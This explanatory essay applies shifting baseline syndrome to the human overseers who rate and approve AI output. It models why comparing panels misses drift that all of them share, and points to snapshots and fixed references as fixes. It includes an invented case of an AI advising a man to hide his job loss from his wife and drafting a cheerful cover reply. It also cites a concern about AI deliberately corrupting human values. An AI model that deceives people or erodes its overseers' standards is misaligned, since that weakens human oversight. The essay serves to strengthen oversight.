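# Shifting baselines in human oversight of AI: drift that every reference point shares

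## What is shifting baseline syndrome, and why would it affect people who oversee AI?

Shifting baseline syndrome is a gradual, unnoticed change in what successive people accept as normal. The term comes from fisheries science, and most research on it concerns the natural environment. For example, someone who grows up beside an overfished sea sees its condition as normal and measures later losses against it. A baseline is the state that a person or institution treats as normal when judging whether something has changed. If the baseline declines along with the thing being judged, a large loss can look like a series of small ones.

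Something similar could happen to the people who oversee AI. Companies train AI on human judgments and rely on people to approve or correct what it does. Those people's standards may change over the years, partly because of the AI they work with. Comparing their judgments with other people's, or with their own earlier ones, won't reveal the change if AI has also shifted the other people's standards and how everyone interprets the old judgments.

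### Pauly's essay

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the syndrome in 1995, in a one-page essay called *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists use the size and mix of fish stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline for measuring change. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline.

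This can happen without anyone being careless. Suppose a fish stock falls by 30% during each of four successive scientists' careers, and each scientist accurately reports a 30% loss since their own career began. The stock has fallen by 76% in total, but no one has reported that.

Pauly wanted his colleagues to take old anecdotes seriously as data. One of his came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because there was no market for them. By the time Pauly wrote, bluefin had largely vanished from the North Sea and neighboring waters.

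People noticed shifting baselines before the term existed. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) quotes H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official who in 1903 asked fishers whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. He remarked on how evenly opinion changed from the younger men to the older. Alleway and colleagues also point out that any comparison over time needs a baseline. The problem arises when people set it by their own experience, or their immediate predecessors', and discount everything earlier.

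Official bodies can do this, just as individuals can. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee drew up restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, the committee based them on data from the previous ten years, although historical records show vast changes there since the early nineteenth century. The goals did not include restoring fish communities.

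### Never knowing and forgetting

Researchers distinguish two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, young people never knew the earlier state, and older people fail to tell them about it. In personal amnesia, people lived through the change but have forgotten it, so they remember the past as close to the present.

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) used large online questionnaires to ask the public how ten UK bird species had fared over the long term. Perceptions of past abundance differed by generation, which is the generational form of the syndrome. A few participants showed the personal form, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). They had a good grasp of which birds are common now but remembered no change. Older participants had a more accurate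 sense of the decline of the house sparrow and the tree pipit, and were more supportive of conserving them.

Generational amnesia occurs when new people replace old ones, so an institution can protect against it by keeping experienced staff. This doesn't help with personal amnesia, which affects the people who stay.

### How good is the evidence?

The best-known figures on shifting baselines come from a 2005 paper, *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, for which Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Old fishers also named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites as depleted. Few of the young fishers appreciated that large fish had ever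 been common, although people who had caught them were still alive and could have told them.

Asking fishers about their best-ever catch is better than asking whether there used to be more fish, because it refers to a specific event. The answers are still biased, since someone who has fished for forty years has had more chances at a record day than someone who has fished for five, and fishers exaggerate. But a 25-fold gap is large enough to suggest a real decline even if both biases are large.

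Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, examined how general the pattern is. They collected 73 quantitative studies from 30 countries that compared people of different ages or years of experience. Some studies measured what each age group considered normal, while others used a less direct measure, how much change each group had noticed. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 13 gave no clear direction. In the other 64, older people held the higher baseline in 55 (86%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 93%) and younger people in nine.

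The studies differed too much in design for Soga and Gaston to pool their effect sizes in a formal meta-analysis, so they used vote counting, which counts each measure once for its direction, regardless of sample size or statistical significance. The average study scored 2.0 out of 5 for quality, which they class as moderate. Publication bias is also possible, especially in fisheries, where researchers often set out to find age differences and may have left null results unpublished. The fisheries-heavy category, depletion of natural resources, had the most lopsided count (22 of 23), compared with 24 of 31 for climate change. All 73 studies questioned people of different ages at a single time rather than following the same people over the years. The review is therefore decent evidence that the direction is common, but weak evidence of how big the shift usually is.

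About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in primary industries, who are a poor stand-in for people whose job is to make judgments. The closest thing to a study of such people is *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021), which surveyed managers of UK nature reserves about current, maximum and target numbers of several bird species. Experience had no significant effect on their answers, and based on a power analysis, any effect a larger sample might have found would probably be too small to matter in practice. This may be because reserve managers have bird counts to hand, though that is only a guess. If so, the result is less reassuring for AI oversight, which has no equivalent of those counts.

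In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) interviewed residents of two rural communities in Brazil, one beside a degraded patch of Atlantic Forest and one beside a patch that a sugarcane company guards. Perceptions of the availability of medicinal trees were fairly stable across age groups, although the researchers had predicted more disagreement between young and old beside the degraded patch. They also mapped who had learned plant uses from whom, reasoning that older people who keep teaching can pass on knowledge of what the forest used to be like. These teaching networks looked more resilient beside the guarded patch.

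### Why surveys are not enough

Suppose old people say the sea used to be full of fish, and young people say it has hardly changed. The stock may have collapsed without the young knowing. Or it may never have changed, and the old may be remembering their youth too fondly, an error that Soga and Gaston discuss as the memory illusion effect. Interviews would look the same in both cases. Only a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory, such as landing statistics, logbooks or scientific surveys, can show which is true.

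Most of the studies in the review had no detailed record of past conditions. Soga and Gaston doubted that the illusion had much effect, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really is deteriorating. Their defence is reasonable, but it relies on general independent records to make up for the missing local ones.

If old and young agree that nothing has changed, either nothing did change or everyone has forgotten the change. This case is harder than disagreement because people would give the same answers either way, and surveying more of them wouldn't help. The Gulf of California study worked because some fishers from the earlier period were still alive, remembered it, and had not adopted the younger fishers' idea of a good day. A survey after their deaths would have found much more agreement.

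### How a single person's standard moves

Personal amnesia is hard to detect in the field, where ecologists mostly lacked dated records of what the same people had said before. Political scientists had such records from surveys and used them to detect it. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) summarises the main results, including a 1986 paper by Gregory Markus that used interviews with American parents and their children from 1973 and 1982. In 1982 the respondents gave their current positions on issues such as welfare spending and equality for women, then recalled what they had said in 1973. Their views had been fairly stable, but they still overestimated the stability.

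In an earlier panel study, about 22% of respondents changed the party they identified with between 1972 and 1976, and 91% of those who changed reported that they had not.

Lowenthal and Loewenstein found the same failure to notice change over a much shorter time. They interviewed 163 Pennsylvania voters in August 1996 and again in October. The voters underestimated how far their positions would move in those two months and, afterwards, how far they had moved. Researchers who surveyed Americans three times around the 2016 election similarly found that people's memories of their earlier opinions of the candidates had shifted towards their current ones, according to PsyPost's *2016 election study uncovers surprising unconscious memory shifts among voters* (2023).

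Lowenthal and Loewenstein adopt the psychologist Michael Ross's explanation that people who try to recall an old attitude mostly don't retrieve it. They start from what they think now and adjust it according to a theory of how people change, usually the theory that they haven't changed much lately. Occasionally the theory makes them overestimate change. Many people believe that everyone grows more conservative with age, so older people remember being more progressive in their youth than they were. If someone asks a colleague whether her standards have changed since 2023, her answer will therefore mostly reflect her theory of how she changes.

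People's standards can shift merely because what they are looking for becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". For some students, blue dots became rare after the first 200. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had called not blue at the start. Students who saw a steady mix did not change their judgments.

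As blue dots became rarer, students began to accept dots as blue that they had earlier rejected. This happened even when they were warned that the change would definitely occur, told to be consistent, or paid for consistency. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead, students began to reject dots they had earlier accepted as blue.

The effect carried over to moral judgment. In the last experiment, 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. When the share of plainly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% for one group, those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. All the participants were Harvard students at a computer in a laboratory. Levari and colleagues tested warnings and payment only in the dot experiments, so it remains unclear whether people can hold an ethical standard steady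 when they try hard to.

The mix of cases was enough to shift these students' judgments, without anyone trying to persuade them. By the same logic, overseers of a well-behaved AI might grow stricter without noticing, and overseers who see a lot of bad output might grow more lenient, although the experiments showed the second effect only in judgments about dots.

Feedback can reverse the direction of the shift. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study, volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When disease was rare, those who got feedback on their answers became more cautious about calling a lesion diseased, the opposite of what happened with the dots. Without feedback, there was only a weak trace of the Levari effect. The standard that people picked up in one block of images also affected how they judged the next. Inaccurate feedback can shift judgments too.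 *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made observers too ready to report cancer.

A radiologist can eventually learn from a biopsy whether a diagnosis was right. Someone who judges whether a piece of advice was ethically acceptable has no such test, only the opinions of other people, whose standards may have shifted too.

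### Why AI needs overseers, and what could change them

No one can write down a formula for good advice, or for honest or harmless behaviour in general, so developers use human judgment instead. People rate what an AI system produces, and training pushes the system towards output that rates well. People also review doubtful cases and decide whether a system may carry out some action or go on sale. Even where another AI does the grading, people wrote the standard it applies. Here, an overseer is anyone whose judgments a developer uses to approve, correct or train an AI system.

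The arrangement works only as well as those judgments. If overseers begin to accept something they should not, training will teach the AI to do more of it, and the overseers will then see more of it.

Exposure means contact with AI influence. It is direct when someone uses AI, for example when an overseer drafts emails with an assistant, asks it about a medical worry, or reads its answers all day at work. It is indirect when the influence arrives through people, texts and institutions that AI has already influenced. A person who has never opened a chatbot still reads news that journalists wrote with one, and has friends who repeat what one told them. Avoiding direct exposure takes some discipline, but avoiding indirect exposure might require withdrawing from society.

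In an invented example, a laboratory employs overseers to rate its AI's personal advice from 1 (wholly unacceptable) to 9 (wholly acceptable). In one case, a man who has lost his job asks whether to tell his wife now or wait until he has a new job. The AI suggests waiting and drafts a cheerful reply for him to use if she asks about work. In the first year, the overseers give this advice an average rating of 4. Three years later, the laboratory slips the same exchange, word for word, into the queue, and it averages 6.

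Since the advice is the same, the overseers' standard must have changed. This is drift, a gradual change in the standard by which people judge rather than in the thing they judge. It could have happened without anyone intending it. The overseers have read thousands of replies that treat a comforting omission as a kindness, some of them well argued. They have asked the AI for advice about their own marriages. Some of the original staff have left, and their replacements grew up with assistants like this one. Those who stayed would say, if asked, that they had always seen the case this way.

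The 6 might also be right, since the first overseers may have been too strict. Drift is a change in standards that can be an improvement, and detecting the change doesn't show whether it is one.

### Three comparative safeguards

A laboratory worried about drift can take sensible precautions called comparative safeguards, which look for drift by comparing overseers with another group or with overseers at an earlier time.

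The laboratory can set up a reference panel, a group kept away from AI influence as far as possible, and compare its judgments with the overseers'. Suppose the laboratory recruits forty people who agree not to use AI and gives them the job-loss case every year. If the panel still averages 4 when the overseers average 6, the two-point gap is a warning that the overseers may have drifted.

An organization can rotate its overseers, replacing them at intervals so that they leave before long exposure to the work has changed them much. Rotation also lets it compare the scores of those who are leaving with the scores newcomers give in their first week.

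Or the laboratory can keep a snapshot, which is a dated record of judgments stored with the cases. It files 500 exchanges from its first year with their scores. Later, it has its current overseers rate the same 500 without seeing the old scores, and compares the two sets of scores.

Levari's experiments show this kind of check working under ideal conditions. The students who saw a steady mix of dots served as a reference panel. Their standard stayed the same, so comparing them with the other group revealed the drift. The early answers served as a snapshot of the standard before it drifted. The researchers also knew the true colour of every dot, but no laboratory will have an equivalent fact for checking advice to a man who has lost his job.

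Outside such conditions, each safeguard depends on something staying unchanged. The panel must have escaped AI's influence, including its indirect influence. Newcomers must come from a world that AI has not already changed. The old scores don't change, but present-day staff must see them as a standard worth returning to rather than as outdated. If AI changes the culture that all these people belong to, overseers and reference points shift together in the same direction. This is shared drift, which engineers call common-mode drift. If the panel and the overseers both go from 4 to 6, the gap between them is zero, so comparing them doesn't reveal the drift.

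Rotating overseers looks especially problematic given Pauly's account of fisheries science, in which new people arrive, take the present state as normal, and measure change from there. A laboratory that replaces its overseers every six months protects them from long exposure at work, but each new group's sense of normal formed more recently than the last group's. Regular rotation may therefore produce generational amnesia.

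### Who has raised the worry

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety for many years, raised the general concern about overseers' values in a 2018 post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations. Even an AI that was trying to help could put people in situations that their moral habits don't cover, or present them with temptations too strong to resist or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai's other neglected problem was AI that deliberately corrupts human values.

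The post is mostly about how values might go wrong and much less about how anyone would notice, and the ecological research is relevant to that second question. Alleway and colleagues describe how Pauly's concept spread to work on oil spills, disaster mitigation and the study of how people use plants, and they argue for using it more widely in the sciences and humanities. No one seems to have fully worked out the comparison with AI oversight.

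### Where the comparison is loose

The biggest difference is that overseers, unlike fisheries scientists, have no fixed unit of measurement. A tonne of cod was the same quantity in 1950 as in 1990. Pauly's scientists measured soundly but started too late, so a historian with enough old logbooks can correct their baseline. An overseer's standard of judgment itself changes. A rating of 6 for the acceptability of advice may not mean in the fourth year what it meant in the first, and there are no records in fixed units to correct it against.

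The reference points in the Levari experiments vary in how much they depend on human judgment. For the dots, the reference was a colour value set by a computer. In an experiment where students judged which faces looked threatening, the "objective" threat of each face was the average rating other people had given it. The reference for the research proposals was also an average, from about 350 Americans on an online work platform. Levari and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. The ratings were good enough for one laboratory session, where nothing had happened to the raters in the meantime, but over ten years the raters might drift too.

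Ecologists can also usually tell whether a change is a loss. Almost everyone would count fewer fish as a loss, whereas a change in moral standards may be a gain. Even ecologists can be too confident about this. Alleway and colleagues warn of "nostalgic pasts", baselines that come more from longing than from evidence. An AI laboratory would make that mistake if it treated its first-year scores as the pure original state. Alleway and colleagues also point out that people sometimes see a recovering species as invasive or overabundant because they grew up without it.

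The AI case is also worse than the fisheries case because an AI adviser can give its overseers reasons, whereas fish affect a scientist's idea of a healthy stock only by being scarce or plentiful. The adviser also talks to the overseers' families, and earlier ratings have selected for answers that people like them find agreeable.

The ecological theory is incomplete. Alleway and colleagues note that researchers have shown that baselines vary over time, but have little empirical evidence on why whole groups shift together and why the shift can go unnoticed. The comparison with fisheries therefore offers a pattern to look for in AI oversight and some lessons about method, but no tested mechanism for predicting how fast overseers might drift.

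## Why does comparing reference points miss a drift they all share?

A short formula shows why drift shared by two groups cancels out when a laboratory compares them. It also shows how long a safeguard based on such comparisons takes to detect drift when a panel is only partly free of AI's influence.

### A model of a group's judgment

Suppose a laboratory gives the same case to a group of people every year and averages their scores. The average has four parts:

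J = S + aD + d + e

J is the group's judgment, here its average score. S is the original standard, the score the group would have given before any drift. D is the shared drift, or how far AI has moved the whole culture's standards since the laboratory began measuring. a is the absorbed share, the fraction of that drift this group has taken on, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). d is the group's own drift, any change in its standard that other groups don't share, perhaps because of a new manager or a revised training manual. e is noise, or chance variation, such as in who answered and what mood they were in.

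In the job-loss case, the original standard was 4. If the shared drift is 2 points, overseers who have absorbed all of it average 6, and a panel that has absorbed half averages 5.

To compare the groups, the laboratory subtracts the panel's average from the overseers'. With 1 for the overseers and 2 for the panel, the gap is

J₁ − J₂ = (a₁ − a₂)D + (d₁ − d₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The original standard drops out of the gap because both groups started from it. (If they started apart, the laboratory can record the starting gap and track how it changes, a method economists call difference-in-differences.) The shared drift, D, affects the gap only in proportion to a₁ − a₂, the difference between the fractions of it that the two groups have absorbed. If both have absorbed all of it, or both exactly half, a₁ − a₂ is zero and D drops out too, whether it is a tenth of a point or 5 points.

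Comparing the groups cancels the drift they share, leaving only each group's own drift and the noise. A fully exposed panel is still worth having because it can show that one team of overseers has grown lenient on its own, but it can't show a drift that all the teams share.

Economists run into this problem when they compare regions to measure the effect of a national policy. If an interest-rate cut raises spending by 1% everywhere, and by a further 1% in regions with many mortgages, comparing regions shows only the further 1%, not the 1% that all regions share. *When Does N Buy Precision* (2026), a paper on statistical methods for such data, calls this the missing intercept problem.

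A similar drift has occurred in medical testing. *Calibration*, a paper on laboratory practice, describes a Norwegian study that measured blood glucose for more than seven years in people presumed healthy and in people with diabetes. Readings rose in both groups because the test's chemicals varied from batch to batch and the manufacturer had not corrected for it, not because anyone's health had worsened. An equal rise would have left the gap between the groups unchanged, so comparing the diabetic group with the healthy one would not have revealed the error.

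### Why more panels don't help

A laboratory might respond by setting up more panels. Averaging many panels reduces noise and evens out the drifts specific to each one, but if every panel has the full shared drift, the average has it too.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Suppose a plant has three pumps, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood, they fail together about one time in a thousand. Adding a fourth pump in the same room would barely lower that rate.

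Buying equipment of different designs gives only limited protection against shared failures. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, pools its failure data on emergency diesel generators from several manufacturers. According to its guidance, a different design may protect against design faults, but the generators will probably still share an environment and maintenance practices. Similarly, a laboratory that recruits panels of different ages, professions and politics reduces some shared errors, but not those that come from living in the same culture.

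*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models that grade other models' answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and with errors that correlated, adding more similar judges could not have raised that figure above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a weaker correlation among ten judges and estimated that they were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Both studies measured errors at one time rather than drift, but the arithmetic applies to any error that judges share.

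*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows how the problem arises in ordinary oversight of a deployed AI system. It analyses 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted and human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer was stricter than another by 0.79 standard deviations. Zhang and Esposito could estimate and remove this difference because the two reviewers scored some of the same batches. After the correction, the agent's reliability appeared to have risen by 0.53 standard deviations, an improvement that the stricter reviewer's arrival had hidden in the raw scores.

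The correction assumes that the reviewers' interpretation of the scoring rules held steady. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that a common drift in both reviewers' standards would be "indistinguishable from movement in the agent". They therefore looked for evidence that didn't come from the reviewers, and found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This makes a real improvement more likely but doesn't prove it, since tickets would also fall if candidates became less inclined to complain.

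### How long a partly exposed panel takes

A panel that avoids AI will probably absorb some of the shared drift indirectly, but perhaps not all of it. In that case, the gap between the panel and the other reference points grows, but slowly.

Suppose the shared drift is 0.2 points a year on the 9-point scale, much slower than in the job-loss example. The overseers absorb all of it, so they move 0.2 points a year. The panel absorbs 80% of it and moves 0.16 points a year, so the gap between them grows by 0.04 points a year.

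Suppose also that each group has 200 people and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the gap, roughly how far chance alone typically moves it, is 1.5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.15. A common rule treats a gap of two standard errors, here 0.3, as a sign of a real difference. At 0.04 a year, the gap takes 7.5 years to reach 0.3, and by then the overseers have moved 1.5 points.

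| Panel's absorbed share | Years until the gap reaches 0.3 | Overseers' movement by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 points |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 points |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 points |
| 0.9 | 15 | 3 points |
| 1 | never | any amount |

The last column doesn't depend on how fast the drift is. If the drift were twice as fast, the panel that absorbs 0.8 of it would reveal it in half the time, but the overseers would still have moved 1.5 points. Their movement when the alarm goes off is the threshold divided by (1 − a₂). Keeping the panel's absorbed share, a₂, low therefore matters a great deal, because each additional tenth increases that movement by more than the one before.

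These times are for the expected gap. Because of noise, a check made when the expected gap is exactly 0.3 has only an even chance of crossing the threshold.

Recruiting more people helps, but detecting a gap of 0.04 after one year would require a standard error of 0.02, and so about 11,250 people in each group. Enlarging only the panel helps little, because with 200 overseers even a panel of unlimited size lowers the threshold only to about 0.21 and the wait to a little over five years. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for detecting change in streams of data, points out that detecting shifts far smaller than the spread of the data always takes more data.

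Experimenters call this problem contamination. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that if some of a treatment's effect leaks into the comparison group and acts in the same direction there, the measured difference moves towards zero. A small gap between overseers and panel can therefore mean that the overseers drifted little or that much of their drift also reached the panel.

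### Comparing each year with the last

A laboratory can also miss drift by updating its reference point too often. Suppose it has no panel and compares each year's overseers with the previous year's. If the true drift is 0.2 points a year and the threshold is 0.3, the average comparison stays below the threshold. After ten years the overseers have moved 2.0 points, from 4 to 6 on the job-loss case, although each yearly change looked acceptable.

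Because of noise, with a standard error of 0.15, a true step of 0.2 will appear larger than 0.3 about one year in four. The laboratory would see an occasional alarm followed by a quiet year or two, and could easily put it down to chance. The shift measured in each alarm year would also be a few tenths of a point, not the accumulated total.

In the model, last year's overseers are a heavily exposed reference group. By year ten, they have absorbed 1.8 of the 2.0 points of drift, an absorbed share of 0.9. Pauly's fisheries scientists had the same problem, though their baselines reset once a career instead of every year.

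Hinder and colleagues distinguish reference windows (the stretch of past data used for comparison) that stay fixed, grow or slide. A fixed window keeps the original data, so in the example it would show the drift at the second annual check, when the gap is 0.4 points. A growing window adds each new year's data to the original, which dilutes it, so the gap in year ten would be 1.1 points instead of 2.0. A sliding window drops old data as new data arrives, so it would show a gap of 0.2 points every year.

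Engineers still have reasons to use sliding windows. *Q-TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor for quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys using the physics of light. The equipment drifts slowly and harmlessly, but against a fixed reference this drift accumulates and makes attacks harder to pick out, so the monitor also compares recent data with the period just before. An attack that builds up slowly enough can evade this sliding comparison, so the monitor keeps the fixed one too, which eventually detects the attack.

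Climate scientists also keep both an updated reference point and a fixed one. The World Meteorological Organization recommends updating the 30-year "normal" every decade, because people planning energy supply or planting crops need to know what the weather is like now. For tracking climate change, it still recommends the fixed period 1961–1990, according to its *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021). With only the updated normals, a warm year in the 2020s could look ordinary.

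*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes a framework for scoring AI outputs that uses a rolling window to detect shifts in scores and periodically rechecks its judges on recent samples. Both reference points move over time. The framework also keeps a record of which policy version applied to each scored output, but someone would have to rescore the old outputs to catch slow drift.

Small changes can each pass a comparison and still add up to a large drift, but they don't always. Medical laboratories accept a new batch of test chemicals if its results are close enough to the old batch's, and one common criterion allows patients' results to differ by up to 10%. Five successive rises of 9% would all pass and leave the readings 54% too high. But *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* (Ambade, Misra and colleagues, 2021) checked three tests at an Indian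 laboratory over five consecutive batch changes each and found no cumulative drift. Random differences tend to cancel, so AI would have to push steadily in one direction for this kind of drift to build up.

This failure is also easier to repair than cancellation between groups. If the laboratory kept every yearly step, it could add them up and find the 2.0 points. Factories do something similar with cumulative sum charts, which add up departures from a fixed target. Their main use is to detect gradual shifts, according to Maghsoodloo's *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (2013). Adding up the gaps between two groups would not recover a drift that both absorbed equally, because the drift did not change the gap.

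### What would reveal a shared drift

The formula suggests three ways to find D. Each supplies something that comparing two exposed groups lacks.

One solution is a reference point that is known not to move. If the panel's absorbed share is 0, the gap equals the overseers' whole drift, apart from noise and the groups' own drifts. Metrologists, who study measurement, needed such a point when they could compare the world's standard kilograms only with one another. Economists also look for one when they study policies that spill over into neighbouring areas. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) assumes that the effects reach only a certain distance, so places farther away remain a sound comparison. *Three's a crowd* (2026) starts from a group that a policy affects neither directly nor indirectly. AI influence travels through media and conversation, so it is hard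 to say what would count as "far enough away".

The laboratory can also estimate the shared drift by comparing two groups that absorbed different shares of it, if it knows how much those shares differ. If the overseers' share was 0.2 larger than the panel's, the laboratory can divide the gap between the groups by 0.2. A gap of 0.3 points then implies a shared drift of 1.5 points, even though both groups moved.

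The 0.2 difference in absorbed share is hard to estimate. The laboratory could record how much each group uses AI, but hours of use aren't a direct measure of the absorbed share, especially when much of the exposure is indirect. If the true difference is 0.1, the shared drift is 3 points, not 1.5. Dividing by a small number also magnifies noise, so a standard error of 0.15 in the gap becomes 0.75 in the estimate of the drift. And if the panel has a slight drift of its own, the estimate of the shared drift will wrongly include it.

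Even without knowing how much of the drift each group has absorbed, the laboratory can use a gap to estimate a range for the shared drift. If the overseers have absorbed all of it, the panel has absorbed between none and 0.8 of it, and neither has drifted on its own, a gap of 0.3 means a shared drift of between 0.3 and 1.5 points. A gap of zero is much less informative, because the laboratory would see it with no drift and also with any amount of drift that both groups had absorbed fully.

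The remaining way is to compare today's judgment with an old verdict on an unchanged case, which a snapshot provides. The stored score of 4 stays fixed, so when today's overseers give the same exchange a 6, the difference is a₁D + d₁ plus noise, and the shared drift doesn't cancel out. With 200 people scoring on each occasion, the slower drift of 0.2 points a year would reach the threshold in 1.5 years, as fast as with a completely unexposed panel.

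The snapshot and the panel are also more useful together. The snapshot alone can't separate shared drift from drift specific to the overseers. If the snapshot shows a 2-point change and the panel still agrees with the overseers, either the drift is mostly shared or the two groups happened to drift alike for separate reasons.

Educational testers have long done this and call it trend scoring. When a test reuses essay questions, raters rescore a sample of the old answers, and the testers check whether scoring has become stricter or more lenient. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the way testers pick the old answers can make the same rater behaviour look stricter, more lenient or unchanged.

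Suppose a laboratory builds its snapshot from the lowest-scoring cases of its first year. Some of those cases scored low only because a harsh rater happened to get them, so their scores will tend to rise on rescoring even if nobody's standard has changed. Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy is to compare the new scores with those that a second rater gave the same kinds of answers at the time. To use it, a laboratory would need two independent scores for at least some cases when it files them, since it can't collect the second one later.

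If the laboratory does this properly, the snapshot will detect the drift, but people can still misread the gap. A fully exposed panel produces no gap to interpret, whereas a snapshot produces a clear gap between 4 and 6. The people who decide what that gap means have absorbed the same drift as the overseers, so 6 seems right to them, and they may well conclude that the early overseers were too strict.

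The facts around a case can also change while its text stays the same, for instance when new research overturns medical advice that was sound in the first year. A different score is then not evidence of drift.

### A moved threshold or a moved ranking

So far the model has represented drift as one number, but overseers' judgments can change in at least two ways. Their threshold can shift, so that they score everything more leniently or more strictly but keep the cases in the same order, or their ranking of the cases can change.

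The first-year overseers scored three pieces of advice to the man who has lost his job, giving 7 to "tell her tonight", 4 to "wait until you have a new job" and 2 to "invent an employer". If later overseers give 9, 6 and 4, their threshold has moved but they still rank the advice in the same order. If they give 4, 7 and 2, they now prefer waiting to telling her. The average score is the same as in the first year, so a laboratory that tracked only averages would miss this.

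Which kind of drift matters more depends on how the developer uses the judgments. If people approve or reject outputs, a moved threshold changes which outputs are approved. If the AI is trained on which of two answers people prefer, adding 2 points to both scores makes no difference, but reversing the preference trains the AI to favor the other answer.

Educational testers distinguish a shift in raters' severity from a change in how sharply they separate strong answers from weak ones. Donoghue and Sgammato simulated both. Neither change reverses which answers raters favor, because the model holds each answer's quality fixed and raters always tend to score better answers higher. Those assumptions are reasonable for most school essays, but people may change their minds about what makes ethical advice good.

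Severity also varies with the kind of question. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the two main reviewers disagreed strongly about whether the agent's pauses were too long, which is a matter of degree, but agreed about whether the video froze. An overseer's drift will probably vary too, so subtracting the same correction from every score could fix some scores and distort others.

Comparing groups misses a shared change in ranking, just as it misses a shared change in threshold. If everyone comes to prefer waiting to telling her, the overseers and the panel will put the cases in the same new order, so the comparison will show perfect agreement. A snapshot can reveal the reversal if the laboratory stored each case's score and not only the average.

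## How was a shared drift found among the world's standard kilograms?

Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one cylinder of platinum-iridium alloy, the international prototype. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it in a safe at Sèvres, near Paris. Other countries have their own platinum-iridium kilograms, which they send to the BIPM for calibration.

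Handling a cylinder can change its mass slightly, so the BIPM almost never used the prototype. After a round of weighings that ended in 1992, it left the prototype in the safe for more than twenty years. In the meantime, staff calibrated everyone else's standards against ten working standards made of the same alloy. The working standards drifted together, and the BIPM did not notice.

### How the drift stayed hidden

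Staff checked the working standards by weighing them against one another. Each weighing gave only the difference between two masses, so to work out the mass of each cylinder, staff had to assume that some of them had not changed. According to the *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015) of the Consultative Committee for Mass (CCM), an international body of specialists, they chose the assumption that made the whole set look most stable since the last comparison.

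Suppose three cylinders have lost 30, 32 and 40 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram). Weighing them against each other shows only that the second has lost 2 µg more than the first, and the third 10 µg more. Staff would treat the first two as stable and record a loss of about 9 µg for the third. The 30 µg or so that all three lost would not appear in the records.

The BIPM raised its stated uncertainty from 2.3 µg in 1992 to 7 µg (seven parts in a billion) in 2013 to allow for some undetected change.

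Comparisons between countries did not reveal the problem either. For *Key comparison of 1 kg stainless steel mass standards* (Becerra, Borys and colleagues, 2014), 16 national laboratories weighed steel kilograms that travelled between them in 2011 and 2012. Fourteen agreed with one another, and Becerra and colleagues took this to demonstrate good uniformity in mass measurement worldwide since 1992. The measurements were uniform largely because the laboratories took their unit from the BIPM. At the CCM's meeting in February 2015, after the error was known, Alan Steele of Canada's National Research Council asked for the wording "apparent world-wide uniformity".

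The same comparison contained a hint of the error, as the laboratories' values averaged 9.8 µg below the BIPM's, with a standard uncertainty of 3.6 µg. Some laboratories may have been relying on calibrations from before the worst of the drift, which would have made them similar to a panel only partly exposed to it.

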